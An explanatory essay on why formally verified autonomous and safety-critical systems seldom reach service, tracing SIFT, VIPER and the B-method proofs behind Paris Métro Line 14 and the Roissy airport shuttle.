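# Why rigorous verification programs for autonomous systems rarely reach deployment

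## What formal verification proves and what counts as deployment

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to establish that a system satisfies a written specification under stated assumptions. It is one of the formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking systems. An autonomous system, such as a driverless train or a drone, is one whose software makes decisions without human control. Since the 1970s, public agencies and universities have paid for proofs that computers controlling aircraft, trains, cars and weapons behave as intended, but few of the proved systems entered service. This is partly because of money and institutions, and partly because of what such a proof contains and leaves out.

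Every formal verification proof has three inputs, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists as a model of the system, a model of the environment in which it acts, and a property that the system should have. The property, written out precisely, is the specification. A verification tool checks whether the modelled system has the property in the modelled environment. If it does not, the tool usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. The proof relates these mathematical objects only to one another, so it does not show whether the models resemble the real machine and the real world, or whether the property is what anybody wanted.

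### A train that must stop

Suppose a driverless train must never run past an obstacle on the track. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) covers nearly the same case for a car. The example below simplifies that case and replaces the car with a train.

The specification is a single inequality, x ≤ c, where x is the position of the front of the train and c is the position of the obstacle. The system model covers the train's motion and a safety controller. The train's position changes at the rate of its speed v, its speed changes at the rate of the commanded acceleration, and it never reverses. The controller runs every T seconds and either lets the ordinary driving software set any acceleration up to a maximum A, or overrides it and brakes at rate b. In the environment model, obstacles stand still, and any obstacle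 newly in view at the start of a cycle is at least v²/(2b) away, the distance the train needs to stop. Some assumption like this is necessary because no controller is safe if obstacles can appear directly in front of a moving train.

The controller cannot change its mind until the next cycle, so it has to plan for the worst one. It permits acceleration only if the gap d to the obstacle satisfies

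d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms give the distance the train covers in one cycle at full acceleration, and the last gives its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and accelerate at up to 0.5, and has a one-second cycle. It could stop in 200 metres if it braked immediately, but the controller must brake once the gap is under about 230 metres. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses a closely similar formula for a train whose braking starts one cycle late.

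Because there are infinitely many possible journeys, the proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout every journey. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2b(c − x), which means that the train can still stop in time. It holds at the start, when the train stands still behind the obstacle, and each control cycle preserves it. The proof assumes that any new obstacle leaves the train enough room to stop. Under braking, v² shrinks exactly as fast as 2b(c − x). The controller accelerates only after checking that the inequality will still hold in the worst case. The invariant implies the specification because v² is never negative, so c − x cannot be negative either. The result covers all speeds, obstacle positions and journey lengths.

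The proof also assumes that the brakes deliver b on wet leaves, that the sensor reports the obstacle's true position, that the computer never misses a cycle, and that nobody drives a lorry onto a level crossing fifty metres ahead. If any of these assumptions fails, the theorem remains true but the train may hit something. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between the design-time model of the environment and the real world the "reality gap".

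Wrong assumptions can also make a faulty controller appear safe. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a controller that never brakes, in a model where obstacles are free to move each cycle. The controller can be proved safe if the model considers only runs in which the obstacle has moved out of the way. In a second kind of error, the assumptions about the vehicle are so restrictive that it can only brake, so the proof establishes nothing about the controller's decisions. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, so no runs remain and any property holds of them. Selvaraj and colleagues propose two conditions on the invariant that, when met, rule out a proof that succeeds through either error.

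"The train never passes an obstacle" is a closed-loop property, which means it concerns the controller and the physical world running together over time. "If the gap is below 230 metres, output *brake*" is an open-loop property, since it covers only the output for a given input. An open-loop property is far easier to check, but it does not by itself establish that the train stops. Closed-loop proofs exist for real railway designs. Platzer and colleagues proved safety and several other properties of the European Train Control System protocol, as *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving (Invited Paper)* (2020) recounts.

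### Techniques

Static analysis examines a program's text for particular kinds of fault without running the program. It calculates with coarse descriptions instead of actual values. To find out whether a program can ever divide by zero, for example, an analyser may track only whether each number is positive, negative, zero or unknown. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number is unknown, so if the program divides by that sum, the analyser raises a warning that may be false. The analysis takes little effort and is mostly automatic, but it checks only modest properties.

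Model checking explores every state that a system can reach. A real program has too many states to explore, so the checker works on a reduced model, for example one in which each whole number becomes either "zero" or "not zero". If the search finds no violation in the reduced model then, for suitable properties, the original program has none. But a violation in the reduced model may not exist in the program. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two variables with the values 1 and 2. Both become "not zero" in the model, which no longer distinguishes them, so the checker reports a fault that the program does not have. Somebody then has to refine the model and run the check again.

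An SMT solver searches automatically for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or shows that there are none. To prove a property, one asks the solver for a counterexample. For the train, the solver would look for a speed, gap and acceleration that satisfy all the assumptions and the controller's rule but break the invariant one cycle later. If no such values exist, that step of the proof is done. SMT solvers build on programs for a simpler problem, finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and those programs became much faster. On the same computer, the best such program of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems, and the best of 2011 needed about 40 seconds.

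With a proof assistant, people (and now AI systems) write the proof, and a small trusted program checks each step. The best-known proof assistants are Coq, recently renamed Rocq, and Isabelle. Because people can devise the argument, this method can prove properties that automatic search cannot, up to full functional correctness, where the specification covers everything relevant that the program does. Writing the proofs takes a lot of labour, often from people with doctorates in the subject.

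The solver timings come from *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), which describes an effort by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to build drones and other vehicles that resist hacking. The same paper plots verification methods on a graph by the effort they take and the strength of their guarantees. Type systems, the rules a programming language uses to reject errors such as adding a number to a name, are at the bottom left. They scale to programs of any size but guarantee little. Proof assistants are at the top right. They guarantee the most, but in 2017 they could handle only programs of up to around 100,000 lines. Model checkers and static analysers lie in between. The graph is a sketch, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that a stronger guarantee takes more work per line.

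### Proof and testing

A test checks how the system handles one input. A failed test proves that the system is faulty, but passing any number of tests does not establish what the next input will do. A finished proof covers every case that the model admits, though a failed attempt shows nothing, because the tool may have been unable to decide. According to Fisher and colleagues, engineers at Amazon Web Services turned to model checking for this coverage, since their systems had astronomically many reachable states and one-in-a-million events occurred every second.

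Unlike proof, testing runs the real system, so it can reveal errors in the assumptions a proof relies on. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers proved in Coq that the translation preserves the meaning of the source. Around 2011, John Regehr's group tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, all in the unverified front end or the hardware model, which the proof had assumed were correct. In the verified part, the group found no wrong translations after six years of processor time, although every other compiler tested had such errors.

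### A ladder of outcomes

"Deployment" can refer to five different outcomes. They need separate names because arguments about whether verification succeeds in practice often depend on which one the writer means.

1. Published: the proof exists in a paper or an archive, and nobody uses the result. A current example is *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which contains a machine-checked safety proof for a controller in the driving software Autoware.
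2. Demonstrated: the verified system has run on real hardware in a trial. The helicopter that flew in DARPA's programme reached this rung.
3. Adopted in part: an organisation outside the project uses a component, a tool or a method from it, but not the whole proved system.
4. Written into a standard: a regulator or standards body requires the method, or builds the result into its rules. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for rating the security of computer products, demands a formally verified design.
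5. Fielded: the system is in routine operational use.

A project need not go through these stages in order. Companies can field a system that no standard mentions, or a standard can require proofs that hardly any product has. Defence agencies use the word "transition" to mean handing a research result to an organisation that will field it. The term can overstate progress, because a contractor that takes over a tool for evaluation is still a long way from using it routinely.

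Even at the lowest level, proofs need maintenance. The Autoware work relied on a published model whose proofs were written for an earlier version of the proof tool KeYmaera X. The newer version had dropped several commands those proofs used, so the researchers had to prove the properties again from scratch.

### How rare is "rarely"?

The survey by Huang and colleagues provides the fullest evidence about verified software in use. It included systems that were deployed and had mathematically proved properties. From December 2020 they circulated a questionnaire, which produced 20 systems, 10 of them relevant. They added cases from the research literature, a list of companies that use formal verification, and the references in what they read. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates, of which 32 met their criteria. They could confirm that 21 of the 32 were still in use or under development.

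Compilers, software libraries and operating systems make up 19 of the 32 entries. Aeronautics and networked applications account for four each, transport for two, and nuclear power, databases and verification tools for one each. The aeronautics entries include the C-130J transport aircraft and the Eurofighter Typhoon, which both carry pilots. Only one entry is a driverless vehicle, the airport shuttle at Roissy in Paris.

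Even 32 overstates the number of fielded systems, because the survey counts a system as deployed if there is strong evidence that several users run it in production or if anyone can get it from the web. It includes CoCon, a verified program for managing academic conferences, which had been used for two of them. The survey's longer version, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (2023), describes another entry, the social network CoSMed, as a research prototype with no user community. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a large share of the projects they first selected were research exercises that their makers abandoned at completion or soon after, and that only a few, including the Roissy shuttle, went into public systems for constant use.

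This evidence doesn't yield a transfer rate, because nobody knows how many verification projects set out to produce something usable. The 65 candidates can't stand in for that number, since a project had to look promising as a deployed system to be listed, and researchers seldom write papers about proofs that came to nothing. In the other direction, the list omits companies that verify software and publish nothing. The survey also found no software for machine learning to include, and its cases come only from Europe and the United States. The figure of one driverless vehicle in 32 therefore describes this collection and isn't a probability of deployment. It does agree with the research literature on robots. The case studies tabulated in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) are weighted toward robot football, foraging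 swarms and rescue scenarios, which belong on the first two rungs. "Rarely" is a fair word for autonomous systems, but the evidence doesn't support a percentage.

Deployment of formal methods is not rare in computing as a whole. Woodcock et al. (2009) surveyed their industrial use after a decade of dispute over whether they suited industry. Chip designers now routinely use model checking and theorem proving. Facebook built a static analyser, Infer, that examines each change a programmer submits, usually in under ten minutes, and programmers must deal with what it finds before the change goes in. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Amazon's developers verified Cedar, a language for stating who may access what. They proved properties of a readable model, then tested heavily that the code in service behaves like the model. Systems with stronger guarantees have also been deployed. *Successes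 in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (Andronick, 2019) reports a growing number of applications worldwide for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of correctness. On this view, formal methods succeeded long ago, and people overlook it because the successful parts became ordinary engineering.

The view is right about software but carries over poorly to autonomous vehicles. Infer establishes that a program will not dereference a null pointer or leak resources. Nobody has to write a specification for these rules, because they are the same for every program, or model the physical environment, because they concern only what happens inside the computer. Chips and kernels do need their own specifications, but they interact with other engineered components that have documented interfaces. A proof that a car will not hit anyone needs both a specification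 and a model of surroundings that have no such documentation. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that an environment model would need for a car in rush-hour traffic.

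## SIFT and VIPER: early proofs about safety-critical computers

Two early and much-disputed verification projects concerned SIFT, an American flight-control computer of the 1970s, and VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s. The researchers tried to prove only that each computer followed its design, and left out its physical surroundings. Neither group finished its proof, though outsiders believed for a time that each had.

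### Voting among processors

NASA expected future airliners to have much smaller stability margins, so that a crew could no longer take over if the flight computer failed. It therefore wanted a computer with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Nobody can show this by testing alone, because a computer that reliable would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. NASA had funded research on fault-tolerant computers since 1972, and SRI International, a Californian research institute, designed SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) for NASA. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a machine made of ordinary minicomputers that tolerates faults by replicating tasks among them.

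SIFT had five to eight identical processors, each with its own clock and memory. At least three ran each task, and the system used the majority result, so two working processors could outvote a faulty one. A separate task looked for processors that had failed permanently, and the other processors then ignored them.

Voting works only if the non-faulty processors start from the same data. An airspeed reading may reach one processor first and be passed on to the others, and if that processor is faulty, it can send them different values. Suppose A passes a reading to B and C, and at most one of the three is faulty. B receives 200 from A, but C reports that A sent it 300. B cannot tell whether A sent two different values or C is misreporting. If A is not faulty, B must accept 200, so B's only safe rule is to accept whatever A sent it directly. By the same reasoning, C must accept whatever A sent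 it. If A did send 200 to B and 300 to C, the two non-faulty processors now hold different values.

Adding a fourth processor, D, solves the problem. B, C and D exchange the values they received from A, and each takes the majority of the three values it then holds, or an agreed default if there is no majority. If A is faulty, the other three are working, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. If A is working and D is faulty, B still receives the correct value twice, once from A and once through C.

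The three-processor argument also applies to three groups of m processors, so 3m processors are too few to tolerate m faulty ones. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport of SRI proved that 3m + 1 are enough if the processors relay messages for additional rounds. Fewer are enough if messages carry signatures that a faulty processor cannot forge. Five processors can therefore tolerate one arbitrary fault at a time, and seven can tolerate two. Lamport and his colleagues later restated the problem in terms of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan of attack, and computer scientists now call the solution Byzantine agreement.

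### What the SIFT proof covered

SRI wrote a short specification of what the whole system should do, and a series of increasingly detailed models between that specification and the program. A design proof was to show that each model implied the one above it. A code proof was to show that the program, written in Pascal, satisfied the lowest model.

NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) is the main record of what SRI achieved and includes SRI's own account. The design proof showed that, as long as enough processors were working, SIFT would run its scheduled tasks, give them correct inputs and mask processor faults in their results. It did not show that SIFT would correctly reconfigure itself after a fault, and it did not connect the design to the probability model behind the one-in-a-billion target.

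The code proof covered much less. The program delivered to NASA predated the lowest-level specification and used some non-standard Pascal to access the hardware, so SRI verified parts of a cleaned-up version instead. The verified parts did not include reconfiguration, clock synchronisation or the exchange of values needed for Byzantine agreement, the result people now remember SIFT for. SRI made little progress on the parts written in machine-level code. One attempt failed partly because the formal definition of the processor's instructions filled the theorem prover's memory.

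NASA invited about 20 researchers, advocates and sceptics of verification, to Atlanta in July 1983 to assess SRI's work. Many had read in SRI's publications that the proof was complete "all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program". The panel agreed that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading". It spent so long working out what SRI had done that it never properly discussed what formal methods could contribute to validating a system.

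The panel also found that three axioms SRI had written to define ordinary mathematical notions were either wrong or inconsistent, and anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms. SRI had argued that people could judge the design by reading only the short top-level specification, but the experts needed a day and a half to understand it. While answering the panel's questions after the meeting, SRI found another gap in its proof.

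Even the incomplete proof was useful, because SRI found four design faults while working on it. In special circumstances, these faults would have left SIFT unable to tolerate certain failures, and they required changes to the design. Even knowing what the faults were, SRI's researchers could not think of a test sequence likely to have exposed them, though this is their judgement of their own work.

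Verification probably also made SIFT harder to use. In the original design, urgent tasks could interrupt others, and the system assigned tasks to processors as it ran. The delivered version had a fixed timetable, and application programmers had to prepare a schedule for every combination of working and failed processors. The panel thought the needs of the proof had probably caused a number of these changes. *An assessment of the real-time application capabilities of the SIFT computer system* calls the result an "unusual and restrictive interface". Fault tolerance also added overhead. Daniel Palumbo and Ricky Butler of NASA measured the operating system in 1985 and found that it took well over half of the available processing time, even after improvements.

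SIFT never controlled an aircraft in service. It went to a NASA laboratory in 1982, and *The SIFT hardware/software systems. Volume 1* describes it as an experimental system for research. SRI told the panel that it had aimed to advance verification rather than to prove SIFT, and by that standard the project did well. Byzantine agreement became a basic part of the theory of distributed computing. SRI's theorem prover, STP, led through several successors to the proof assistant PVS. Rockwell Collins, a large supplier of aircraft electronics, later worked with SRI to verify parts of a commercial processor, the AAMP5, using PVS, as the company's Advanced Technology Center (2003) recounts. NASA also paid for that work.

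### VIPER and its four levels

VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) came from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it for uses in which a fault could kill people. They kept it simple, with few instructions and no interrupts, and made it stop whenever it detected an error.

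The team described the chip at four levels. The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and registers. The major-state machine breaks an instruction into steps, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The block model shows the main components and their connections, and the gate-level design is detailed enough to manufacture from. Proving that the gates implement the top-level specification required proving that each lower level implements the one above it.

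| Link in the chain | Work done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cullyer's proof by hand, then Avra Cohn's with the proof assistant HOL | Cohn finished the proof after correcting errors in the model |
| Top level to block model | Cohn's proof in HOL, which bypassed the major-state machine | Unfinished |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |
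| Gates to physical chip | Independent manufacture by two companies | Outside the reach of proof |

The one finished proof established less than it might seem to. Cohn, of the University of Cambridge, explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the same expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels of description the proof compared, so the proof did not show that VIPER could add. The top-level specification also omitted resetting the chip and halting when the memory failed to respond, so no proof against it could cover these safety features.

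Some of the missing steps looked trivial. To add two numbers, the top level kept the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit sum, while the block model kept the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. An engineer can see that the results are the same, but nobody had yet proved in HOL the general facts about bit strings needed to show this. The arithmetic unit was too large to simulate whole, so RSRE checked the link to the gates by simulating four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering argument for the rest.

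NASA commissioned an outside review from Computational Logic, a Texas company that was developing its own verified processor. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, concluded that RSRE had simulated the chip extensively and checked it informally, but had not formally verified it. Their verdict is hard to dismiss as rivalry, since Cohn had already reached a similar one. Kershaw, the project leader, wrote the foreword and accepted that the proof was incomplete. By then RSRE had replaced the simulation method with a more automatic tool, which confirmed the low-level design of a newer version except for some comparators.

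Cohn's proof uncovered several mistakes in the major-state machine. In one, the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The manufactured chips did not have these mistakes because they were not built from that model. This limited the proof's value, since if a model's errors do not carry over to the product, its correctness may not either. SRI had the same problem when it verified a cleaned-up program that NASA was not running.

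### The lawsuit

VIPER went on sale while its proof was still under way. Advertisements called it the first commercially available microprocessor with a proof that the chip conformed to its specification, and the magazine *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip". In 1988 Charter Technologies, a small English company, signed a contract to sell and support VIPER's software tools, but sales were poor. In January 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court, alleging among other things that the ministry's claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*).

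The incomplete proof was probably not the main reason VIPER sold badly. Customers were reluctant to give up processors whose faults they already knew, and VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses. Government policy also prevented the ministry from requiring its own projects to use the chip. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project and a signalling system for Australian level crossings had adopted it, and nobody had found a design fault in the chips themselves.

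The court would have had to decide what "proof" means. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, colleagues of Brock and Hunt, defined a formal proof as a chain of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanical rule. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics is unproved by this standard, and that engineers could accept the less formal arguments that satisfy mathematicians. The sociologist MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted such a lawsuit in 1987, because mathematicians had changed their standards of proof over the centuries. But the dispute did not depend wholly on the definition, because RSRE had not shown that its simulations covered every case, which is a gap even in an informal argument.

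### Can anyone trust a proof that nobody reads?

Two members of the SIFT panel, Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, had already published a well-known attack on program verification. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing and using it, rather than by checking a long chain of formal logic. They explain the proof to colleagues, circulate drafts and send it to referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and the theorem becomes credible as it survives this scrutiny. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

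De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs never go through such a process because they are long and dull, and people don't discuss them with colleagues. Readers can therefore only accept them on faith or reject them. They added that real programs change constantly and have complicated specifications, and concluded that verification was "bound to fail". The journal printed replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The paper is now a classic, though Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that a colleague of the editor reprinting it objected to its "polemical overreach".

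SIFT and VIPER both support one reply to the objection that verification proofs go unread, which is that a machine can check them. SRI's researchers found so many small faults in the SIFT specifications with their prover that they said they would now have little confidence in a proof without mechanical checking. Cohn's machine-checked proof of VIPER took six months and over a million steps of inference, but it exposed errors in the major-state machine that Cullyer's three-week handwritten proof had missed. Only the program that checks the steps needs close human scrutiny, and many people can examine it once and then rely on it for every later proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem using Coq. Verification has also developed its own social process, in which users of proof assistants share and extend libraries of lemmas, including the kind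 about bit strings that Cohn lacked.

Machine checking did less to answer the other objections. SRI's prover accepted the faulty axioms, and people had to find the errors. Modern proof assistants reduce this danger by letting users define mathematical notions from a small fixed foundation instead of adding axioms. People still have to judge the specification, which can be hard, as the SIFT panel's day and a half showed. They also still have to repair the proof when they change a verified program.

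The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that proof applies only to abstract objects such as algorithms. In his view, no proof can guarantee how a program will behave on a computer, because a running program is a physical process whose behavior can be learned only by observation. Ten verification researchers protested in a joint letter that he had misrepresented their field. Specialists at SRI had already conceded his main point when they told the SIFT panel that even a complete design proof could not prove the system "reliable". But VIPER's advertisements claimed a proof about a chip, and Kershaw, in his foreword, accepted Fetzer's point.

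Fetzer's argument would hold even if every proof were perfect, so better proof checking cannot answer it. But verification can move the assumptions to places where people can test them. SRI's researchers argued that a proof lets engineers measure simple things, such as how often components fail, and deduce properties of the whole system that they could never measure directly. They also pointed out that testing and proof rest on different assumptions, so each can catch errors that the other misses. Cohn was more cautious about how much proof added. She guessed, while saying that this was not an expert opinion, that proving an abstract design correct still contributed little to the reliability of a real system compared with everything from mechanical parts to staff training.

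## Driverless trains in Paris: verified software in daily service

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. By then, engineers had proved the correctness of the software that stops the trains safely and controls the doors. A driverless shuttle at Roissy (Charles de Gaulle) airport followed in 2007. Unlike SIFT and VIPER, both systems had finished proofs and went into daily public service. Both teams used the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised in the 1980s for developing a program and its proof together.

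### SACEM

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, turned to proof after difficulties with SACEM, a computer system to supervise the drivers on line A of the RER, the city's express railway. Work on SACEM began in 1977. Its safety program ran to about 60,000 lines, and RATP worried that it might not be safe. Abrial and others therefore worked backwards from the code to a formal model of what it did. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) reports that this work exposed more than ten unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989.

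Proof had now revealed dangerous faults in a system that RATP was about to run itself. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) recounts that RATP decided to use formal methods systematically. According to *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012), RATP, the national railway SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS invested heavily in making B usable in industry. The result was a software tool called Atelier B.

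### The B method step by step

A development in B starts with an abstract machine. This consists of variables, an invariant that they must always satisfy, and operations that change them. Suppose a line is divided into blocks, stretches of track that only one train may occupy at a time. The variable pos gives the block that each train is in, and the invariant is

pos(t) ≠ pos(u) for any two different trains t and u.

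An operation called advance(t, b) moves train t into block b if no train is there, and otherwise leaves t where it is. It specifies the result but not how a computer should check whether b is empty.

The tool then generates proof obligations, the statements that someone has to prove. One is that the invariant holds at the start, which is true if the trains start in different blocks. Another is that advance preserves the invariant. When t moves into b, the other trains stay in their different blocks, and none of them was in b, so no two trains share a block.

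The next step is refinement, which replaces part of the machine with something closer to a program. Here the developer adds an array, occ, with a true-or-false entry for each block, so that the program need not look through all the trains. A linking invariant relates the array to the original variable:

occ(b) is true exactly when pos(t) = b for some train t.

The operation can now become code:

```
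if not occ(b) then
   occ(pos(t)) := false;
   occ(b) := true;
   pos(t) := b;
end if;
```

This produces new proof obligations. If both invariants hold before the code runs, its effect must be one that the abstract operation allows, and the linking invariant must still hold afterwards. The second line needs the most care because it marks the train's old block as empty, which is correct only if no other train is there. The original invariant guarantees this. If the developer forgot the line, the proof would fail because the array would show a train in an empty block.

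Developers repeat this process until the whole model uses only constructs found in ordinary programming languages. They prove each step as they go, so they find mistakes close to where they made them. A translator then converts the model into Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems. The Roissy software contains almost the same refinement as the example. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (Badeau and Amelot, 2005) shows a set of occupied blocks turning into an array of true-or-false values.

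A real train straddles two blocks as it crosses from one to the next, and the computer has to infer where it is. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) explains how Line 14, also called Météor, does this. Sensors detect trains on fairly long sections of track, which the software divides into shorter "virtual blocks" so that trains can run closer together. In every cycle, the software uses the sensor readings, the positions that trains report and the result of the previous cycle to work out which virtual blocks might be occupied. As a precaution, the Roissy software counts a block as occupied whenever something interrupts the light beam at either end, which is one of its proved properties.

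### Size and effort

Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, compares the two projects. In both, only the safety-critical part, about a third of the software, was written in B.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from B | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Estimated effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

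The Roissy shuttle had almost twice as much code as Line 14 but needed less proof by hand. Siemens, its supplier, had built tools that did much of the refinement automatically, though the resulting code ran about 10% slower.

Huang and colleagues report that the Roissy software has 158,612 lines of code, with 1.16 lines of B for each, and that its interactive proofs took about 50 person-days. Abrial's estimate is nearly twice that, because he assumed that a person completes 15 proofs a day and counted all of the roughly 1,400 obligations that needed an interactive proof. Badeau and Amelot report that 745 separate demonstrations settled these obligations, which would take about 50 days at the same rate. The ratio of 1.16 also overstates the specification's length, since tools generated 118,000 of the lines of B.

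Interactive proof was a small part of the work at Roissy. The abstract model took 55% of the labour, and the concrete model, which was the version refined into code, took 24%. About a third of the effort on the abstract model went into analysing the requirements documents and asking questions about them. Proof of all kinds, including the time people spent getting the automatic prover to succeed, took about a quarter of the project's labour.

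### Faults found after the proof

The usual account of Line 14 is that nobody found a bug after the proofs were finished. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) reports that neither testing nor nine years of operation had revealed one, and that the safety software was still at version 1.0. Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B.

RATP's policy was to validate safety software independently, using different methods from the supplier's. For Line 14, its engineers built 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator. Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP made 400 criticisms of the specifications on safety grounds and found 110 anomalies in three versions of the safety-critical software. The supplier corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

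The two accounts may be compatible. RATP's engineers worked alongside the developers, so they may have found some anomalies before the proofs were complete. Others may have come from code that matched its B model when the model itself did not reflect the requirements correctly. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break the figure down, so neither explanation can be confirmed. The 400 criticisms are easier to interpret because they concerned the specifications, which were assumed to be correct in the proofs. Line 14's good service record is therefore evidence for proof combined with an unusually thorough independent check, but the contribution of each cannot be determined from it.

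### What the proof left out

At Roissy, people had to compare the B model with the requirements by reading both. Track layouts, train lengths and other data were also separate from the proved code, so the same program could run on different sections of line. The code was correct only if these data met certain conditions. RATP tested the Line 14 data by reconstructing the original track description from the files the supplier had generated, and this test alone uncovered many errors.

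The proof also depended on its tools being correct. Nobody had formally verified the provers in Atelier B, as Lecomte acknowledges in *FACS FACTS* (2026), the newsletter of the British formal methods group BCS-FACS. Users could add their own proof rules, and a false rule could prove a false statement. The Roissy team had 290 rules to validate. An automatic prover confirmed 243 of them, and people checked 20 entirely by hand.

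Hardware and sensor faults needed other defences. Both systems ran on a "coded" processor, which attaches a check code to each value so that a hardware error that corrupts the value is likely to be detected. When CLEARSY used B to build a controller for platform doors on Line 13, it modelled the sensors as working normally. A separate team estimated how often outside disturbances would disrupt the sensors and what the consequences would be. Engineers then checked these estimates during an eight-month trial with about 96,000 trains.

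Even with correct software and hardware, a railway is safe only if its trains, signals and operating procedures are sound as a whole. Engineers have since used Event-B, a version of B for modelling whole systems, to check the reasoning behind claims that a railway is safe. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe et al., 2020) reports that they first did this for the New York subway, and that Paris now does it for all its new automatic metro lines.

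### Why it reached service

Railways suit this kind of proof. A train can only move along its track, so the software can describe its surroundings with a map of blocks and switches, and the operator controls nearly everything on that map. Platform doors on Line 14 keep passengers off the rails. Most of the safety logic uses whole numbers and true-or-false values, which helps because Badeau and Amelot say their process does not suit programs with floating-point numbers, the usual computer approximation of decimals. The safety program also runs as a single uninterrupted task, repeated every 350 milliseconds on Line 14, so the proof does not have to consider programs interfering with one another.

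Above all, a train can stop when something goes wrong, which an aircraft in flight can't do. If the software can't determine the train's position or detects excessive speed, it can apply the emergency brake, and a stationary train is usually safe as long as the trains behind it stop too. Because the train can stop, most of the software could also be left unproved. The proved part sets a point that the train must not pass and enforces that limit, while ordinary software handles tasks such as stopping smoothly at the platform.

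Most metros meet these conditions, but most suppliers did not adopt B. Paris differed because its customer, RATP, asked for proof and could judge the result. RATP's tender documents called for proof with B or another method that the bidder could show to be equally powerful. RATP also had its own laboratory for assessing safety software, with about 25 staff by 2019. Lecomte and colleagues say that in their experience companies use formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they speed up a process about tenfold. They attribute the use of B on Line 14 to the customer.

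RATP later had to stop requiring B in its tenders, because only two suppliers used it and European procurement rules required fair competition. It therefore returned to the approach it had used on SACEM. Its engineers now translate a supplier's finished code into a formal model and use automatic solvers to prove safety properties. This works on code written in other languages without B, so RATP can obtain proofs even when a supplier has no interest in producing them.

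Railway standards helped, but they do not explain the original decision. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, dates from 2001, three years after Line 14 opened, although the developers of Atelier B had already worked towards its requirements in the 1990s. It grades software by safety integrity level, from 0 to 4, according to how much safety depends on it. Boulanger's slides, *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, reproduce part of the final draft of the 2011 edition, which recommends formal methods for specifying requirements at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends them at levels 3 and 4. But the draft also highly recommends structured methods and decision tables at levels 3 and 4, and developers need to use only one of the listed techniques, so a supplier can meet the standard at the highest level without proving anything. The standard does give a supplier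 that has used proof a recognised way to get credit for it.

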